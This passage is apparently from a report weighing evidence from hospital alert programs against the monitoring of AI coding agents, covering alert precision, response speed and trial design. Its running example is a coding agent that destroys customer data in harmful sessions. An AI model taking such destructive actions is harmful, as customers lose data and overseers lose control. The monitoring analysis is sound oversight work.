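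Repair time is also only a partial measure of harm. If a faulty tool update makes the coding agent destroy data in six sessions an hour, cutting the repair from 60 minutes to 20 spares about four customers, but it doesn't help anyone whose data was destroyed before the alert went out.

### Evidence from AI monitoring

There is much less direct evidence for AI systems. Naveed and colleagues found a monitoring approach or tool in 78 sources. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine report tests in live production. For generative AI, the category that includes the coding agent, most of the evidence comes from vendors' claims and other material outside academic journals.

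A test in live production does not necessarily measure outcomes either, because a monitor may detect drift correctly on real traffic while nobody acts on the alert. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of responsible AI in production and found that existing systems tend to detect, document or govern isolated parts of the process, and rarely connect a monitor's signals to the people accountable for acting on them. Many of the studies propose a design or prototype, and fewer evaluate it in realistic or long-term use.

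A gaming platform recovered from failures faster after a company introduced the alert filter AlertGuardian. This is probably the closest result to a hospital outcome. Like the British and Saudi hospital studies, the pilot had no comparison group, and it did not test playbooks separately.

Playbooks may work despite this lack of evidence. Most companies have little reason to publish a trial of an internal procedure, and severe incidents are too rare for a trial to produce results quickly. Still, a company that adopts a playbook for its AI system is relying on reasoning, experience with ordinary software, and studies of hospital patients.

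### How far the hospital results apply to AI agents

The biggest difference between the kidney trials and AI monitoring is how well the response works. Wilson and colleagues (2021) note that there are no proven strategies for limiting acute kidney injury, so doctors who responded promptly may have had little to offer. Blocking a deletion before it runs, however, prevents it nearly every time. The disappointing kidney trials are therefore weak evidence against automatic containment. They are more relevant to problems that engineers don't know how to fix, such as an agent that behaves strangely for reasons nobody understands, where a fast, well-organized response may still achieve nothing.

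Hospital patients also have nurses and doctors looking after them whether or not an alert goes off. The St. Louis trials measured what alerts added to that care, and the staff probably already knew that many of the flagged patients were very ill. Nobody watches the coding agent's sessions as they happen. An alert about a harmful session is likely to be the company's only warning, so it can add more than an alert about a patient on a staffed ward.

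The hospital results also look too favorable as a guide to AI monitoring because hospital staff have more time to respond. Kaiser's program gives them 12 hours of warning, enough for a remote nurse to read a chart and talk to a colleague. A similar chain of human checks would be too slow to stop a coding agent's deletions, though it could suit problems that build up over hours.

Kaiser's alerts are also precise enough for people to screen, since even a patient just at the threshold has an 8% chance of deteriorating. The coding agent's alerts are that precise only in the more favorable case for its second model. In the less favorable case, the person screening alerts would have to read more than 100 traces to find one harmful session. Kaiser could also spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which Escobar and colleagues say many other hospitals could not do. A small AI company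 might have to share a monitoring service with others or limit human screening to its most serious alerts.

The most easily transferable parts of Kaiser's program are organizational. Alerts go only to people whose job is to respond to them, so nobody else is interrupted, and someone later checks that the agreed steps took place. No study has separated the effects of these features, so a company that copied only one could not expect Kaiser's results.

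An AI company would also find it harder than a hospital to measure success. Hospitals record deaths reliably, even when no alert went off. The coding agent's company learns about many harmful sessions only if a customer complains, so better monitoring could raise the number of harmful sessions recorded while the true number falls. The company should therefore judge a playbook by the share of known incidents in which the response prevented the loss.

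A randomized comparison of a new playbook with the old one could take many months. Suppose the new playbook cuts the share of harmful sessions that end in a loss from 50% to 25%. The comparison would need about 55 harmful sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 10 harmful sessions a month, this would take 11 months, even if the monitor caught every one.
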